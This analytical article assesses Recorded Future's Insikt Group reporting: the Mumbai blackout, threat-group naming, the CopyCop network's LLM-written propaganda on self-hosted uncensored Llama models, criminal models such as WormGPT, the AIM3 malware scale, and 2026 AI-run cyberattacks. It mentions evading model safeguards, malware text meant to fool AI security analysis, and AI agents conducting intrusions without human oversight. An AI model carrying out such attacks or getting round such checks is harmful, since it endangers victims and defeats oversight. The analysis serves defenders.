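- On 1 March, Maharashtra's home minister, Anil Deshmukh, said a preliminary report by the state's cyber police raised the possibility of sabotage. The Wire reported that it described 14 Trojan horses that attackers may have planted on the state electricity board's server, and 8 GB of unexplained data that may have come from abroad.
- The state's energy minister, Nitin Raut, later told the state assembly that the blackout was a cyberattack, according to The Quint.
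- On 2 March, the national power minister, R. K. Singh, blamed human error. Kumar (2021), in *No Chinese attack behind Mumbai blackout*, quoted Singh as saying that two teams had investigated, and that one had found cyberattacks but no connection to the outage. Singh also said there was no evidence that China or Pakistan was responsible for the attacks.
- China's foreign ministry denied the hacking allegations.

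The technical account favours Singh's view of what caused the blackout. *Power Blackout in Mumbai* (2021), an answer India's Ministry of Power gave to parliament weeks before Insikt's report, says that Mumbai's network was cut off from the national grid at 10:02 and that almost all power generation inside the area then shut down. A government committee recommended better protection systems, planning and maintenance. The answer didn't mention a cyberattack.

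The state and national governments each had some reason to prefer their own explanation. The committee had recommended improvements at Maharashtra's load despatch centre, so sabotage would have been a more comfortable answer for the state, while the national government was responsible for the security of the wider grid. The state's public findings showed at most that someone had broken into a server, and there is no public evidence that a command switched off the power. The blackout was probably an ordinary grid failure, even though hackers had targeted the power sector.

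### Too many names

Security companies often give the same hackers different names, and critics complain that they do this for marketing. A company that invents a name gets its brand into news coverage whenever journalists use that name. The overlap can be confusing. For example, the white paper lists ten other names that overlap with BlueBravo, including APT29, Cozy Bear and Midnight Blizzard.

Recorded Future replies that it doesn't want to add names unnecessarily but cannot see all the evidence behind another company's group. If two companies have different victims and servers in their data, treating their names as synonyms could hide a mistake. In Recorded Future's own table, for example, another company's name, Earth Baku, overlaps with both RedGolf and TAG-22, which Insikt tracks separately.

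That reply is convincing for new or uncertain clusters like RedEcho, but weaker for famous groups. Under its 2021 rules, Insikt used the most widely recognised name when public evidence clearly matched a known group, which was easier for readers. Insikt now lists the overlaps, which removes some of the confusion, but readers still have to look them up.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a more detailed attribution framework than Insikt's in 2025. It also uses the Diamond Model, but has three stages: activity clusters, temporary groups and named actors. Analysts grade evidence with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. These grades still depend on judgement, but they let a reviewer see which evidence an analyst trusted too much. Insikt publishes the thresholds for its labels but no comparable scoring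 system, so readers have to judge the evidence from each report.

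## What has it reported about malicious use of generative AI?

The Insikt Group mostly sees what attackers make with AI, because it studies websites, servers, malicious files and forum posts. Companies that run AI models, such as Claude's developer Anthropic, can also see the prompts people type and the accounts they use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operator whose AI agents checked whether security products had caught its malware and rebuilt it if they had. An outsider who found only the finished program could easily have missed this process.

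AI companies also miss some misuse. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude, but not how they use a model on their own server. In May 2026, Google reported that attackers were seeking anonymous access to the best commercial models through middlemen and automated account registration. Anthropic also publishes its most notable cases, so its reports are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. One of Insikt's most detailed AI investigations concerns a propaganda network that appears to have moved to its own models, where no AI company could monitor it.

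### CopyCop's first websites

CopyCop is Insikt's name for a Russian influence network that publishes political stories on fake news sites. Researchers at Clemson University found it first, and the New York Times reported their work on 7 March 2024. They had linked DCWeekly, a known disinformation site, to new sites that imitated defunct American newspapers. DCWeekly's operator, John Mark Dougan, is a US citizen who fled to Russia in 2016.

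In Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (May 2024), Insikt then mapped more of the network and examined its use of AI. It counted twelve websites with names such as the Boston Times and the London Crier. By March they had published over 19,000 articles, not counting DCWeekly's. Most were stories from real outlets, such as Fox News, Al Jazeera or Russia's Gazeta, that an LLM had translated or given a political slant.

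The operators carelessly left the prompt in more than 90 articles. It was an instruction to attack the Macron government's liberal policies from a conservative position and side with working-class French people. Other articles included the phrase "an AI language model", or a note that the text portrayed Russia and Donald Trump favourably and Joe Biden unfavourably. Each site seemed to upload new articles automatically every hour.

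A leftover prompt is among the strongest evidence of AI use. But the 90 articles were less than half a percent of the total, and all of them appeared on one site and drew on two French outlets, La Croix and TV5Monde. An LLM probably rewrote most of the other copied stories too, though Insikt could not say how many.

The technical evidence that one operator ran the sites is stronger. Several shared encryption certificates, which linked them in small groups, and Matomo, a free program for measuring website traffic, connected the groups. The analysts tried site numbers in turn on the network's Matomo server and found twelve valid ones. These matched the twelve sites on Insikt's own list, except that the server tracked a forum called XposedEm instead of an abandoned imitation of the BBC's website.

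### Who is behind it

The Diamond Model suits hacking better than propaganda, which may involve no malware and no break-in. For CopyCop, Insikt used a framework from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, which sorts evidence by type:

- **Technical:** the sites shared certificates and an analytics server, and some of them ran on a server in Russia.
- **Behavioural:** CopyCop promoted material from InfoRos, a fake news agency that Insikt links to the GRU, and from a foundation that the Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin once financed. Russian state accounts and two covert networks, Doppelgänger and Portal Kombat, promoted CopyCop's stories in turn.
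- **Contextual:** Dougan had a history of pro-Russian activity, the stories fitted Russian aims, and they appeared during a wider Russian propaganda push.

Insikt also cited earlier findings by Clemson and others. All this is good evidence that Dougan ran the network from Russia in Russia's interest, but weaker evidence that the Russian state was involved. Dougan lived in Russia, so he could have used a Russian server without the state's involvement, and an embassy can share a false story without having ordered it. Dougan said the new sites were his own and denied that they belonged to a Russian influence operation.

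Insikt saw only a "realistic possibility" of government support or oversight. The New York Times had linked the sites to remnants of Prigozhin's former troll factory, but Insikt found no evidence of such a link beyond CopyCop's promotion of the foundation. Insikt was inconsistent about how likely it was that the operators were in Russia, calling it "likely" in the summary and "very likely" in the section on attribution.

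The stories that spread furthest were mostly created by people rather than AI. One was a false claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, King Charles's former residence, and a single post sharing it got over 250,000 views in a day. Recorded Future nevertheless concluded that the operators had probably shown that AI-generated disinformation was viable at scale. They had shown that AI could fill a dozen websites cheaply, but not that anyone read or believed the content.

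### CopyCop's own models

The network then grew quickly. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (September 2025), Insikt reported at least 200 new websites, on top of 94 aimed at Germany that it had described in February. Some posed as a fact-checking organisation and published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

These totals somewhat overstate the growth. About a quarter of the roughly 140 French addresses on Insikt's list are mirrors, copies that help keep a site online if someone takes down its main address. The figure of 200 therefore seems to count addresses rather than separate sites. Many sites also did little. Of 35 new ones aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's original stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news.

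By this time Insikt thought that CopyCop was running its own "uncensored" models, which someone has altered so that they refuse fewer requests. It had several clues:

- In January 2025 Dougan told a meeting in Moscow that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama, Meta's freely available model.
- In an article from February 2025, leftover text gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ended, as January 2023.
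- A website tied to Dougan had a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with models on their own servers.
- Dougan showed French television a script that restarted Ollama, a program for running models locally.

Dougan may exaggerate, but the script and the login page are stronger evidence than his claims. Together, the clues make self-hosting very plausible, though they don't rule out some continued use of commercial services.

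Insikt's attempt to identify the model is much weaker. The analysts judged a small version of Llama 3.1 the closest match and gave its cutoff as March 2023. They then picked the two most popular uncensored versions. Popularity is poor evidence of which version one person chose, especially when Dougan had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train a model further. The cutoff dates also differ by two months, though the cutoff a model gives for itself is often wrong.

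The versions are also mixed up. Judging by their names, both candidates derive from Llama 3, which was released before Llama 3.1. The analysts took the March 2023 date from Meta's documentation for Llama 3, so they may have just written the wrong version number. But the version matters because the date was a large part of their argument.

Insikt also stated the claim more firmly in the key findings than in the detailed discussion. In the discussion, it wrote that one of the two models was "potentially being used", although it had called this likely a page earlier. In the key findings, it wrote that both models "are likely being used". Someone who read only the key findings would think Insikt had found two models in use, but one was an educated guess.

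Other organisations supplied the best evidence of state support for CopyCop. According to Recorded Future, the US Treasury and the Washington Post linked Dougan to the GRU and to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow, and reported that the GRU had helped pay for the AI servers. Recorded Future also cites several organisations whose work broadly supports its account of CopyCop's aims, targets and infrastructure, including VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online. By September 2025 Insikt considered GRU support very likely, a big change from the year before that seems to depend largely on other organisations' findings.

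### Criminal forums and the annual report

Insikt has less direct evidence of how criminals use AI, so it also looks at what they discuss. Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats*, which covers events into mid-2025, reports a significant fall in forum references to guides and tools for using LLMs in crime. Insikt attributes the fall to criminals having become familiar with the technology.

That is plausible, because reports of actual use were increasing. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of attacks that probably or certainly involved AI, has 27 entries for 2024 and 80 for 2025. It includes only attacks that someone wrote about, so greater attention may explain some of the increase. Still, a fall in forum talk doesn't mean that criminals lost interest in AI.

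Sellers also offer models specifically for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Insikt found that these were generally altered versions of ordinary models. In 2025 it noted three new ones, Nytheon AI, Xanthorox AI and GhostGPT, which were better presented but offered only what criminals could get by evading the safeguards on other models. Some attempts to use AI failed completely. Recorded Future's *Generative AI* (2025), a slide presentation, describes AI-written scripts that could not effectively encrypt or wipe files, and a request to the chatbot Grok that produced an invented list of sellers. Models have improved a great deal since then.

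AI takes up a modest part of the group's output, judging by Recorded Future's *2026 State of Security* (2026). One of the report's six sections, about four of its 51 pages, is about AI, as is one of its five key findings. The report also mentions AI in passages on scams, ransomware and false identities, but it gives far more space to wars and state-linked hacking. In the foreword, Gundert wrote that 2025 "was not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations".

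The group also checked its earlier forecasts. It had expected AI to contribute to a major breach involving online business software, but acknowledged that attackers had not yet combined the two in any meaningful way. Some of its other AI claims need more care, such as the report's figure of a 300% rise in synthetic identity document fraud in early 2025. The report omits that the linked source, Sumsub, sells identity checks and that Sumsub's headline was about the United States.

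### Five levels of AI malware

Recorded Future created the AI Malware Maturity Model (AIM3) to help defenders separate real threats from marketing. Its paper *AI Malware* defines AI malware as offensive software whose development or behaviour depends on generative AI, and rates eleven cases up to November 2025.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | People build prototypes and demonstrations | PromptLock, ransomware from an academic project |
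| 2. Adopting | Attackers use AI for familiar tasks, such as writing code or phishing emails | OSSTUN, a program for controlling infected machines that the Chinese group RedGolf developed with Google's Gemini |
| 3. Optimizing | AI becomes part of the attack | Lamehug, an infostealer that gets commands from an online model while it runs |
| 4. Transforming | AI plans and carries out several steps, with a human involved | A Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025 |
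| 5. Scaling | AI runs whole campaigns without human oversight | None at the time |

Ten of the eleven cases were at Levels 1 to 3. The Claude Code campaign was the only one at Level 4, and Recorded Future called it highly contested, partly because people still contributed about 10% of the effort at some decision points. Recorded Future's slides in *How Threat Actors are Weaponizing AI* (2025) appear to raise further doubts about the same case. They describe a system that very likely took highly skilled people to build, and whose hacking output was of unknown accuracy.

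The scepticism was useful because researchers and companies announced four "first-ever" cases of AI malware or AI-run attacks between July and November 2025, and several turned out to be experimental or underwhelming. Recorded Future also had a commercial reason to exaggerate AI threats, which makes its restraint more credible. It made one mistake in the *2026 State of Security*, which included PromptLock among ransomware campaigns that Insikt had observed, although the company had already classified it as an academic demonstration.

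Some of the ratings are hard to follow. Level 4 is for "AI-native offensive frameworks", and Recorded Future describes Villager, a Chinese tool for testing defences, in nearly the same words but puts it at Level 3. FRUITSHELL is at Level 2 because it contains text meant to fool AI-based security analysis. This shows that its developer knew about AI, but not that the program depends on it, so FRUITSHELL may not be AI malware by the company's own definition. The finding of a single Level 4 case therefore depends partly on how the company applied its scale.

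The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, reported that attackers had begun using new AI-enabled malware in active operations, and called this a new phase. Google and Recorded Future agreed on many of the facts about this period, but Google emphasised that such malware was in use at all, while Recorded Future emphasised how limited it was.

### The attacks of 2026

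In February 2026, Recorded Future repeated its AIM3 assessment and wrote that fully autonomous AI attacks "remain theoretical". In March, Insikt reported that AI was not yet widely visible in attackers' infrastructure.

The February judgement is now out of date. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reported the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) writes that the hackers' AI agents found software flaws, wrote code to exploit them and carried out the intrusion without a human at any stage. Stolen data on one of the hackers' servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The attack appears to meet the main test for Level 5, operation without human oversight.

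The evidence for Level 4 also now goes beyond one disputed case. Anthropic found that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it described from December 2025 to August 2026, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. CyberInsider reported another case from Google's investigations, in which a criminal used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours.

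The change also appears in published cases. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, AI did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 80 attacks from 2025, and in 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. Across all years, AI ran 25 attacks on its own.

Insikt could not have known all this in February. Anthropic's cases go back to December 2025, but the company did not publish them until September 2026. Before then, the best evidence against Recorded Future's assessment was in Anthropic's records.

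Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) seems at first to support the less alarming view. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on computers protected by its parent company, whose products blocked all 12. Most of the rest were demonstrations, tests of security products, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached.

However, the data from those computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so they cannot show what happened in 2026. Unit 42 also counted malicious files, a method that could miss the attacks Google and Anthropic described. In those attacks, much of the AI ran on the attackers' side, and the victim's computer might never receive a file recognisable as AI malware.
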